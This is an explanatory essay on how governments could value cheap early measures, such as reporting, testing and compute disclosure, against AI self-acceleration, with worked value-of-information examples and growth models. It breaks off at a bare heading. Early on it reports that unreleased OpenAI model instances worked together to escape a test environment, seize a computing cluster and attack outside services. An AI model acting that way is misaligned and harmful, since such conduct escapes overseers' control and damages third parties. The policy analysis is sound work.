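# The value of information from early, low-cost government responses to AI self-acceleration

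## What are the cheap early measures, and what are they meant to find out?

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do some or all of the work of developing better AI systems. The leading AI companies already do this. Self-acceleration is any speedup in AI progress that results from this automation, and nobody yet knows whether it will be sharp, mild or too small to matter.

Governments can take cheap early measures, such as requiring companies to report how they use AI in research, testing the models themselves, and asking who is using how much computing power. They can also slow or pause AI development, or ban parts of it, but the lost medicines, products and growth would be hard to defend if the danger proved small. Much of the case for the cheap measures rests on what a government could learn from them about whether it needs the more drastic ones. Decision theory has a standard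 method, the value of information, for putting a figure on how much such learning would help. It applies here much as it does to a medical test or an oil company's trial well.

### Automation, acceleration and the view from outside

Two kinds of employee do most of the technical work at an AI company. Research engineers write and debug code, run experiments and assemble data. Research scientists choose which ideas to try and interpret the results. According to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), AI was most useful for the engineering in 2025. The paper records a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held that July with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. One machine learning researcher there said that on well-chosen tasks a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours.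 An employee of a leading company was using internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built alone.

Those are anecdotes, but later evidence also covers the scientists' half of the job. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, describes an open-ended project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses on an unsolved problem in AI safety. The models achieved a 97% improvement in performance, while two human researchers given a similar amount of time, five to seven days, achieved 23%.

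None of this guarantees self-acceleration. A company could hand all its coding to AI and still have to wait for scarce chips, slow experiments or the few people with good judgment about what to try next, and researchers disagree about how much such bottlenecks will slow progress. Two independent organizations supply most of the outside measurement. Epoch AI is a research group that runs its own benchmarks and tracks industry trends. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit evaluator best known for measuring how long a task, in human working time, an AI system can complete. As of August 2026, Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent speed-up, as IFP noted, although Anthropic's own benchmarking put its Mythos models on a new, higher trend line. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) reports that in November METR estimated Anthropic's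 models were improving at well-specified tasks at roughly double the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the difference to the use of AI in research and development. This is the most direct sign of self-acceleration so far, but it covers only one company and tasks with clear instructions, and research often lacks both clear instructions and an agreed test of success.

Outsiders depend on such estimates because they can't see the process themselves. Companies often let their researchers use a new model internally (called internal deployment) before releasing it to customers, or without releasing it at all. Toner and colleagues expect the gap between internal use and public release to widen if automation becomes important to a company's competitive position, since a company that gains an edge from its best model has a reason to keep it to itself. Companies' disclosures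 about their research are voluntary and patchy. They have little incentive to spend money collecting the figures, some of which are commercially sensitive, and a firm looking for investors may prefer to release only the flattering ones.

Progress in the laboratory may also take time to have effects elsewhere. A system that is excellent at AI research might still need a lot of data, or a lot of trial and error, before it could do much in medicine or manufacturing. This delay would give governments time to respond if they knew about the progress. If they didn't, they could face what Toner and colleagues call "major strategic surprise", in which research accelerates enormously in secret with few visible effects, and then the resulting systems begin to operate in the outside world and suddenly have a very large impact. The workshop's participants disagreed widely about how likely this is, but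 broadly agreed that it is possible and that it justifies preparation now. Their judgment that it is possible rests more on argument than on data.

Faster progress matters more if it is hard to supervise. The workshop's participants worried that automation would leave people with less understanding of the research and less time to review it, just as the systems became more capable. A model can also affect people outside the company before it is released. IFP recounts that in July 2026, several instances of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a test environment, take over one of the company's computing clusters and attack outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face.

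### The response ladder

A response ladder orders government responses from cheap and mild to costly and restrictive. Its low rungs are the early measures, which mainly gather information and come in three main kinds.

Mandatory reporting would reveal facts that only the companies know. Toner and colleagues list several useful ones, including the size of the tasks that staff delegate to AI, the gap between the best internal model and the best released one, and the pace at which training techniques improve. California's SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already require some disclosure from frontier developers, but as of January 2026 they did little to bring out this kind of information.

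Government evaluation means that officials test a model's abilities themselves. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, does this work through voluntary partnerships with companies. Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and the power to advise senior officials directly. In September 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would instead set up an evaluation program under the Secretary of Energy.

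Compute disclosure covers the specialized chips used to train and run AI systems. If research becomes highly automated, how many automated researchers a company can run will depend heavily on how many chips it has. A record of who holds the chips, and how their time is split between research and serving customers, would therefore help show who could accelerate. IFP's proposals in this area are modest. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau would track sales of US chips, and intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor computing abroad.

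Intermediate measures prepare for restriction or make it conditional. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. The letter did not define "pace". In IFP's version, the government sets thresholds for risky research activities in advance and, if a company crosses one, uses incentives to move its staff and chips toward safety work or toward spreading existing AI. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the same month, is also preparatory, because it would not slow any developer until someone used the switch. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful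 systems to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down.

Two proposals from September 2026 show what the most burdensome measures could look like. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence. Sanders' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines this as either a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who broke the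 prohibitions could face up to 20 years in prison.

The bill would outlaw any system with a "precursor" trait, and the first trait listed is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The ban covers both internal and external deployment. Del Schlangen objects in Reason that the bill would ban AI now in use, because its sponsors say today's models can already automate research. The objection is strong against the current wording, though a sponsor who thinks today's research automation is already too dangerous might accept that result.

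The second proposal, Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act, would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that alter their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), the agency would also license the training and deployment of frontier models, and independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory.

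Neither proposal is law. The Sanders–Casar bill is before both chambers, as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Its chances have improved somewhat since the November midterm elections, which gave Democrats the majority in the next Congress, but Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, doubted that the party's moderates would support it, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. If the bill has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Casar has said that he wants a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, which he thinks some Republicans might back. Khanna's bill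 was still a plan when he described it to the press in late September, and no report of its introduction had appeared by early December. At the state level, KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a legislative package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

### What makes a measure an information purchase

An early measure is an information purchase if it has a price, yields a signal, and that signal could change a later, more expensive decision. For example, a home buyer pays a few hundred dollars for an inspection, gets imperfect information about the roof, and may then withdraw or offer less. If she would buy the house at the same price whatever the inspector found, the inspection isn't worth the fee, however accurate it is.

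Early measures can have drawbacks beyond what the government spends on them. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, who make the general case for building government capacity early, write in *Radical Optionality* that the cost would fall almost entirely on taxpayers, with a negligible burden on companies. That seems right for funding an evaluation office, but less clearly right for mandatory reporting. Some participants in the CSET workshop who had worked in government spoke well of what companies already tell agencies informally, and Toner and colleagues warn that a strict legal duty could give company lawyers more say over what officials hear. A government that requires reports might therefore lose information that companies now share informally.

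The signal also has to look different depending on whether the danger is real. Such signals are hard to find because people who expect slow progress and people who expect an explosion can both explain away much of the evidence against them. When a model struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, for example, the first group could blame a limit on its general intelligence, while the second could blame a shortage of good software tools that would soon be fixed. Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may fail to settle the dispute, but they still think better data is worth collecting. A signal can be useful to a government even if it doesn't persuade the most committed experts on either side.

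For early measures to be useful, the later choice must still be open. The sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act regard the existing evidence as sufficient, so a quarterly report on research automation would be unlikely to change what they want done. The report would be equally useless to an administration that had ruled out restrictions under any circumstances. Early measures are most valuable to a government that is undecided and able to act on what it learns. That ability takes time to build, so the Kill Switch Act could make reporting and evaluation more valuable even though it would gather little information itself.

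A measure can be cheap without providing information about self-acceleration. IFP's 23 recommendations include spending on cybersecurity, biosecurity and electricity supply. These may all be good ideas, but a better-defended power grid would not show whether AI research is speeding up. Some costly measures do include ways to gather information. Khanna's proposal, for example, includes resident auditors, which a government could adopt without the ban. A long pause might leave less to learn, because the clearest evidence about self-acceleration comes from watching development continue.

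Many early measures have benefits besides the information they produce. A company that expects a government evaluator to examine its next model may build it more carefully, and a firm that must report incidents has a reason to prevent them. These benefits belong in the overall case for a measure, but they should be counted separately from the value of the information because they arise even if no signal ever changes a decision. Counting them together would make a weak signal look strong. A reporting rule could be worth having for deterrence alone, but the case for it would then need evidence that companies behave more carefully under such rules.

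## How is the value of a piece of information calculated?

The value of the home buyer's inspection is the loss she can expect if she decides now minus the loss she can expect if she decides after reading the inspector's report. A government deciding whether to restrict AI development can calculate the value of information the same way if it can list its options and the possible states of the world, give each state a probability, and estimate its loss for each combination of option and state.

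Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the theory in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). In *Value of Information* (2017), Jackson, Presanis and colleagues credit them with the concepts and give the modern versions of the formulas used below. Ronald Howard developed the idea in "Information Value Theory" (1966), using the example of a company that is bidding for a contract and does not know how low its rivals will bid. He asked how much the company should pay a clairvoyant to tell it. That amount is the most the company should pay any real source, such as a consultant or a spy, for the same information.

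### A choice between two options

Suppose a government must either carry on, letting AI development continue as it is, or restrict it with a measure that causes significant losses of its own, such as a pause. Self-acceleration is either dangerous or not. The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Losses are measured on a single scale that covers everything the government cares about, from lives to economic growth.

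| Option | Loss if the danger is real (10%) | Loss if it is not (90%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Restrict | 30 | 10 | 12 |

Restricting still loses 30 units when the danger is real, because it is expensive and may not remove all the danger. When the danger is not real, restricting wastes 10 units.

The 10% is the prior, the probability the government gives to the danger before new evidence arrives. The probability it gives afterwards is the posterior. To find the expected loss of an option, the government multiplies each possible loss by its probability and adds the results. Carrying on has an expected loss of 0.10 × 100 + 0.90 × 0 = 10, and restricting has an expected loss of 0.10 × 30 + 0.90 × 10 = 12. Without further evidence, the government should carry on.

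It would not take much to reverse that choice. Let B be the benefit of restricting when the danger is real, which is 100 − 30 = 70, and let C be the cost of restricting needlessly, which is 10 − 0 = 10. If p is the probability of danger, restricting is better whenever p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C. Solving for p gives the decision threshold:

threshold = C / (B + C) = 10 / 80 = 12.5%

The threshold is low because failing to restrict a real danger is seven times as bad as restricting needlessly. It depends only on the losses, so officials can agree on the threshold while disagreeing about how likely the danger is, or the reverse. A critic who accepted the other figures but believed that a needless restriction would lose 30 units would set the threshold at 30%.

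### Perfect information

Now suppose a clairvoyant offers to tell the government whether the danger is real. There is a 10% chance that she will say yes, in which case the government will restrict and lose 30. Otherwise it will carry on and lose nothing. Its expected loss before hearing her answer is therefore 0.10 × 30 = 3, compared with 10 if it has to decide without her. The expected value of perfect information, or EVPI, is the difference, 7 units. The general formula is:

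EVPI = min E[L] − E[min L]

L is the loss, E is the average over everything still unknown, and min means choosing the option with the smallest loss. The two terms differ only in the order of E and min. A government deciding now must average each option's loss over the possibilities, then choose one option for all of them. With perfect information, it can choose the best option for each possibility, and the averaging comes afterwards.

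The expected value of perfect information (EVPI), here 7 units, is an upper limit on the value of any evidence. If a reporting rule would cost the equivalent of 8 units, the information alone would not justify it, however accurate the reports were. The limit is 7 rather than 10 because even a government that knew the truth would lose 30 units whenever the danger was real.

Most decisions involve several unknowns. The expected value of partial perfect information, or EVPPI, is the gain from learning one of them exactly while the rest stay uncertain. If φ is the unknown in question, then:

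EVPPI(φ) = min E[L] − E[min E[L | φ]]

The vertical bar means "given", so E[L | φ] is the expected loss once the government knows φ.

For example, the government may be unsure how much a needless restriction would cost. Suppose the 10 units in the table are the average of two equally likely figures, 4 and 16. If the government learned that the cost was 4, the expected loss from restricting would fall to 0.10 × 30 + 0.90 × 4 = 6.6, so it would restrict and save 3.4 units compared with carrying on. If it learned that the cost was 16, it would carry on, as it would have anyway, and gain nothing. The EVPPI of the cost is half of 3.4, or 1.7 units.

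The EVPPI of the danger is still 7 units. Learning both facts is also worth 7, not the sum of 8.7, because a government that knows whether the danger is real no longer needs to know what a needless restriction would cost. In general, the values of separate pieces of information can't simply be added together.

### An imperfect signal

Real measures provide less information than a clairvoyant would. Suppose that one of them produces a signal, which is either an alarm or silence. The probability of an alarm is 70% if the danger is real (the signal's sensitivity) and 20% if it is not (its false-alarm rate).

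Imagine 1,000 governments in this position. The danger is real for 100 of them, and 70 of those hear an alarm. It is not real for the other 900, but 180 of those hear an alarm too. Of the 250 governments that hear an alarm, then, 70 face a real danger, which is 28%. Of the 750 that hear nothing, 30 face a real danger, which is 4%. These two percentages are the posteriors. Bayes' rule gives the same results directly, with s for the sensitivity and f for the false-alarm rate:

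posterior after an alarm = s × p / [s × p + f × (1 − p)]

posterior after silence = (1 − s) × p / [(1 − s) × p + (1 − f) × (1 − p)]

After an alarm, the probability of danger is only 28%, but that is well above the 12.5% threshold, so the government should restrict.

| Signal | Probability | Posterior | Expected loss if it carries on | Expected loss if it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 25% | 28% | 28 | 15.6 |
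| Silence | 75% | 4% | 4 | 10.8 |

An official who acts only if the danger is more likely than not would not act even after an alarm, and would face an expected loss of 28 instead of 15.6.

If the government takes the better option each time, its expected loss is 0.25 × 15.6 + 0.75 × 4 = 6.9. Without the signal it was 10. The expected value of sample information, or EVSI, is therefore 3.1 units. In the formula, y stands for the result of the signal:

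EVSI = min E[L] − E[min E[L | y]]

The signal is worth buying for its information if it costs less than 3.1 units. This limit is less than half the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), even though the signal is usually right.

The same figure can be reached by looking only at the cases in which the signal changes what the government does. There is a 7% chance that the danger is real and the alarm sounds, and the government then saves 70 units by restricting. There is an 18% chance of a false alarm, and the government then loses 10 units by restricting needlessly. In the other 75% of cases it carries on, just as it would have done without the signal. The gain is 0.07 × 70 − 0.18 × 10 = 4.9 − 1.8 = 3.1. For a government whose prior is below the threshold and which restricts only after an alarm, the general version is:

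EVSI = p × s × B − (1 − p) × f × C

If this comes out negative, the government does better to ignore the alarm, and the EVSI is zero.

In this calculation, the signal makes the outcome worse more than twice as often as it makes it better (18% against 7%). It is worth having only because the improvements are so much larger than the losses. Most restrictions that follow an alarm will turn out to have been needless, so a government that used the signal correctly could easily get a reputation for overreacting.

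### A signal that changes beliefs but is worth nothing

Suppose instead that the signal has a sensitivity of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 45%. An alarm is now only slightly more likely when the danger is real than when it is not. An alarm raises the probability of danger from 10% to 11%, and silence lowers it to about 9%. Both probabilities are below the threshold, so the government carries on either way. Its expected loss remains 10, and the EVSI is therefore zero.

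The weak signal is still evidence, so a careful observer should change her mind slightly after seeing it, and a researcher might reasonably publish it. But it has no value for this decision on its own, though several weak signals together might cross the threshold.

The reason is clearer on a graph with the probability of danger on the horizontal axis and the expected loss of the best option on the vertical axis. The line rises steeply from zero while carrying on is best, then bends at 12.5% and rises more slowly, because beyond that point the government restricts. Any signal replaces the prior with a set of possible posteriors whose average is the prior. For example, a 25% chance of 28% and a 75% chance of 4% average out at 10%. A straight line between the points on the graph at 4% and 28% passes beneath the bend. At 10%, it is 3.1 below the graph, and this gap is the EVSI. The posteriors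 from the weak signal are both to the left of the bend, where the graph is straight, so there is no gap.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms draws a diagram of this kind, with gains instead of losses. He also reproduces one that Frank Ramsey sketched in unpublished notes in the 1920s.

An alarm multiplies the odds of danger by s / f, the ratio of the signal's sensitivity to its false-alarm rate. The government's prior odds are 1 to 9 and the odds at its threshold are 1 to 7, so an alarm can change its decision only if the ratio is greater than 9/7, or about 1.29. The better signal meets this requirement with a ratio of 3.5, but the weak signal, at 1.11, does not.

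Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, estimate how many strokes a city or country would avoid by halving air pollution from transport. Their central estimate is 375 a year, with a plausible range of roughly 120 to 800. In one version of the example, the policy is worth adopting only if it prevents more than 500, so on present evidence the authorities should not adopt it. Better data that moved the estimate to 450 would have no value, despite the substantial change, because the decision would stay the same. If the data showed that the true figure was 600, the authorities would adopt the policy, for a net gain equivalent to 100 strokes avoided.

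### Can free information do harm?

The weak signal's value is zero rather than negative because the government can always ignore it. The statistician I. J. Good proved a general version of this in 1967. If information is free, a rational decision-maker who expects to use it properly can't expect to do worse by looking at it, and can expect to do better if there is any chance that it will change her choice. Ramsey had made the point earlier in his notes, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) identifies a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as a neglected forerunner.

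In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow explain the proof by comparing it to tax policy. Suppose the US government wants to maximize total income after tax. It would do at least as well by choosing the best tax regime for each state separately as by choosing a single regime for the whole country, since it could still choose the same one for every state. Similarly, a signal lets a decision-maker choose separately for each possible result.

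The guarantee applies only to expected losses, since a false alarm can still lead to a worse outcome. It also depends on several assumptions, none of which is certain to hold for governments.

Information is free only if getting it requires no sacrifice of any kind, including time and lost opportunities. If the danger grows while a government waits for a report, the report isn't free, even if the government pays nothing for it.

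Gathering the information must also leave the facts unchanged. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is. In policy, the greater worry is that other people will react. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, credit the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that such reactions can leave people worse off than if nobody had acquired the information.

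An AI company that expected an alarm to trigger a pause might rush to finish its most dangerous work first. In the example, the 70% signal lowers the expected loss from 10 to 6.9 if the probability of danger stays at 10%. If rushing raised that probability to 20%, the expected loss with the signal would be 11.8, and the government would have been better off without the signal. The break-even probability is about 16%. Companies might also hide evidence, which would usually make the signal less valuable but not harmful, as long as the government knew how much they were hiding.

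The decision-maker must also update her beliefs correctly and act on them sensibly. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion from every experiment and then deliberately picks the worst option. More realistically, a government might restrict whenever any alarm sounds, because ignoring one would look negligent. If it did this with the weak signal, its expected loss would be 10.55, worse than the 10 with no signal at all, even though the signal is free and undistorted.

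London and Mohseni list some more technical exceptions, one of which matters for a disputed subject like self-acceleration. The guarantee can fail if the decision-maker has only a range of probabilities for the danger rather than a single figure.

Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger exception. Someone glances at a clock that has one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings, and she can only tell where the hand is to within one position on either side. She can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the position is an odd number, or the same price for a matching bet on even. Before she looks, each bet has a 50% chance of winning, so neither is worth buying. Suppose the hand is at 53. Her glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities, two of which are even, so she buys the bet on even and loses. She buys the losing bet wherever the hand points, so she would do better not to look.

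The example works only if she can't tell exactly which three positions are still possible after her glance. If she could, and she knew how her eyesight worked, she would realize that the hand must be at the middle one. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can have evidence without being able to tell exactly what it is. This problem probably matters little for a government reading a report with a fixed list of possible results, because it can see which result it received.

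### When one signal is better for every decision

The value of a signal depends on the losses at stake, but a government may have to design a reporting rule or an evaluation program before it knows what decisions it will face. It would then help to know that one signal is better than another whatever the decision. The statistician David Blackwell worked out when this is possible.

Signal B is a noisy copy of signal A if someone who sees A could produce a signal that behaves exactly like B by blurring A at random, without learning anything more about the truth. According to Blackwell's theorem, A is at least as good as B for every possible decision if and only if B is a noisy copy of A.

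Anyone who has A can add the noise herself and then do whatever she would have done with B, so having A can't leave her worse off. More surprisingly, if B is not a noisy copy of A, then B is strictly better for some decision. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a short proof. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved the equivalence for cases with two possible truths, such as danger and no danger, and left the general question open. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credited Sherman and Stein with extending it to experiments with any finite number of outcomes, and then removed the restriction to finitely many outcomes.

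The weak signal in the example is a noisy copy of the better one. A government could reproduce it from the signal with 70% sensitivity and a 20% false-alarm rate by passing on each alarm with 53% probability and replacing each silence with an alarm with 43% probability. The resulting signal would sound an alarm 50% of the time when the danger is real and 45% of the time when it is not. No government, whatever its losses or its prior, therefore has a reason to prefer the weak signal at the same price. By the same logic, an evaluator's full test scores are always at least as useful as a pass-or-fail verdict based on them, if reading the scores takes no extra money or effort.

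Many pairs of signals cannot be ranked like this. For example, a jumpy signal with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 50% misses far fewer dangers than the 70% signal but sounds far more false alarms. Neither is a noisy copy of the other. Adding random alarms to the 70% signal until its false-alarm rate reached 50% would raise its sensitivity to only about 81%, well short of 95%. Discarding the jumpy signal's alarms at random until its false-alarm rate fell to 20% would reduce its sensitivity to 38%, well below 70%.

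Which of the two is more valuable depends on how bad the danger would be:

| Loss from carrying on if the danger is real | EVSI of the 70% signal | EVSI of the jumpy signal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.1 | 2.15 |
| 200 | 2.1 | 3.65 |

When the loss is 100, the government will carry on unless it gets an alarm worth acting on, so false alarms are a serious drawback. When the loss is 200, the threshold falls to 5.6%, below the 10% prior, so the government will restrict unless it gets reassuring evidence. If the jumpy signal stays silent, the probability of danger falls to about 1%, which is low enough for the government to carry on. An agency asked to build the more accurate of these two tests would first need to know what the government would do without a test.

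## Which unknowns about self-acceleration could change the decision?

In the worked example, the danger was a single fact with a 10% chance of being true. A real government would have to build up that figure from its answers to several narrower questions:

- How much of the work of AI research do AI systems do?
- How much does this speed up the growth of AI capabilities?
- Are the returns to research high enough for the gains to compound?
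- Will a shortage of computing power hold progress back?
- Will skill at AI research carry over to other fields?
- Will human oversight keep up?

The first four unknowns determine how strong self-acceleration will be, and the last two how much harm it could do. Some of the answers may come too late to affect the decision.

### From automation to faster progress

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a median forecast that AI systems will be doing more than 99% of AI research and development by 2032. Its author, Thomas Kwa, assumed that AI could already do between a quarter and a half of the work in January 2026, and that AI software was becoming five times as efficient each year. He describes his inputs as educated guesses and built the model in about 15 hours, so the exact year deserves little weight. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often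 do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering) puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from an earlier estimate of about 15%. IFP notes that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have also named 2028.

Even 99% automation would not necessarily make progress extremely fast. Kwa relies on Amdahl's law from computer science. If AI does a fraction f of the work almost instantly, people have to do only the rest, and research labor becomes 1 / (1 − f) times as productive. Automating half the work doubles productivity, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. But research also needs computing power, and if that is held fixed, the ranges in METR's model imply that going from no automation to 99% would raise research output by a factor of only about 1.6 to 5. The forecast of 300 to 3,000 times as much output by 2035 depends on more chips, more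 staff and automation well beyond 99%.

If automation is already speeding up progress, capabilities should be growing faster than before. Among the 2026 readings described earlier, Anthropic's benchmarks and METR's November estimate suggest a speed-up, while Epoch AI's benchmarks showed none as of August. These findings are compatible if Anthropic has pulled ahead while the industry as a whole has stayed on trend. METR's later figure makes a speed-up at Anthropic more likely, but results from a few new models aren't enough to tell whether a jump is a one-off or the start of a steeper trend.

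The cause of any acceleration is also hard to identify, because companies are adding chips and staff at the same time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an estimate that better software accounts for 46% of the recent growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, and additional computing power for the rest. IFP points out that even full automation might only keep the current trend going. A steady trend would not rule out an effect from automation, since progress might have slowed without it. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that AI is already accelerating the company's development work, but that AI that designs its own successors does not exist yet and is not inevitable.

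Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, offer a way to measure how close the feedback is to sustaining itself. They multiply three effects, and progress accelerates without more people or chips if the result is greater than 1:

(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI capability) > 1

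The second and third terms are elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. The condition requires each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. A rough calculation from engineers' reported gains gives about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, though the figure has been rising. In a July note on the work, researchers at METR (2026) called the calibration "very loose". They thought the most uncertain link was the effect of more capable models on algorithmic progress, and said they could not rule out a substantial acceleration.

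### Do the gains compound?

The return to research, the first term in that condition, is one of two parameters at the center of the economic debate. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, call it r, the number of times AI software doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. Software here means everything except the chips, including algorithms, training methods and data. It doubles when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the same AI.

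Once AI does all the research, each doubling of the software also doubles the research workforce. But the easiest discoveries come first, so each doubling takes more work than the last, by a factor of 2^(1/r). Dividing by the larger workforce gives:

time for the next doubling / time for the last one = 2^(1/r) / 2

If r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. With r = 3, the next four take about 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. The formula implies infinitely many doublings in less than three months, though physical limits would end the process before then. If r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. With r = 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The software would still improve about 30-fold in under a year, so an r below 1 would not be enough to reassure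 a government.

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over, because human research also has returns. If effort has grown steadily, r is the number of times efficiency doubles in a year divided by the number of times research effort doubles. Tadepalli estimates that research staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, or 1.24 doublings. Estimates of yearly efficiency gains vary much more. Those that Cunningham and colleagues collect run from 1.5-fold, for small models, to 10-fold:

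| Yearly gain in efficiency | Doublings a year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.7 |

The choice of efficiency estimate alone can thus determine whether the model predicts an explosion. Counting computing power as part of research effort would lower all three values of r, because the stock of chips has grown faster than staff.

Eth and Davidson made a best guess of 1 to 4, drawing on fields such as image recognition (1.4) and computer chess (0.8). They cut it to roughly 0.5 to 2 because past software progress happened while computing power was growing quickly. Researchers may have found easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, and would find fewer with a fixed stock of chips.

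### Can more researchers make up for scarce chips?

The other disputed parameter measures how well extra researchers, human or artificial, can replace computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard economic formula in which research effort F depends on research compute K and labor L:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

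The weight γ reflects the importance of compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, shows how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). Suppose the two inputs have equal weight, both start at 1, and only labor grows:

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labor | With 10,000 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
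| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |

If σ is 0.5, research effort can at most double, however many AI researchers a company runs. An explosion would then require ideas to become so much easier to find that a fixed team of humans could also cause one. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. If σ is greater than 1, the compute shortage would not by itself prevent an explosion, which would again depend on whether r exceeds 1.

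To estimate σ, which measures how easily labor and compute can replace each other, the study examined whether four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) shifted toward compute as it became cheaper relative to staff between 2014 and 2024. The baseline model estimated σ at 2.58, which means that labor can readily replace compute. A second model assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the latest models, so experiments become more expensive as models grow. Its estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labor can't replace compute at all.

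The data are too weak for us to tell which of these results is right. There were only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and no direct figures for research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, which amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate, that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and experiments used the rest.

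There are plausible ways around a shortage of computing power. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much. AI researchers might also design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. But small experiments will help less if they stop being informative about much larger models.

Over a longer period, AI could help produce better chips. The newsletter Import AI describes a 2026 model by Tom Davidson, Anton Korinek and two colleagues in which automating 20% of hardware research is enough to cause explosive economic growth. Automating 17% of both hardware and software research, or 13% of tasks across the whole economy, would also be enough. Automating all software research alone would only just reach the threshold. These figures are probably too low. In World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive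 growth*, the economists acknowledge that the 13% figure assumes no bottlenecks from tasks that only humans can do, although they believe such bottlenecks are important.

### The newest estimate

Tadepalli's October 2026 model separates efficiency, which is how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing power, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. Without efficiency gains, a fixed number of AI researchers is spread over more and more tasks, and without capability gains, the tasks left to humans limit the pace of research.

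The central estimate of the return is 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, and each has to exceed 1. The 95% ranges are wide, at 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, and an explosion followed in 49% of the runs, but he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. His finding is about where the process eventually leads, so it is compatible with the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues that the feedback is still too weak under current conditions.

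His analysis of the uncertainty is more useful to a government than the 49%. Learning the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for learning all five other inputs together. However, the model leaves out computing power for experiments, so it can't show how much a government would gain by resolving the disagreement over Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

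### Would it matter outside the laboratory?

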